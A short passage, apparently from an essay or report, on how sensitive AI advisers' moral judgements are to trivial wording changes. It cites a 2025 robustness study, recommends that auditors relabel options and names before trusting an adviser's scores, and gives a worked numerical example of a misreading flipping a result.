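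Small changes in wording can affect all such results. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as trivial as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Before anyone relies on an AI adviser's scores, an auditor should relabel the three sanctions, change Dana's and Eli's names, and have the adviser score the citizens' statements again. If the adviser had read Ruth's statement as giving the long sentence 19 instead of 20, B would have won the first calculation by 17.1 to 17.0.
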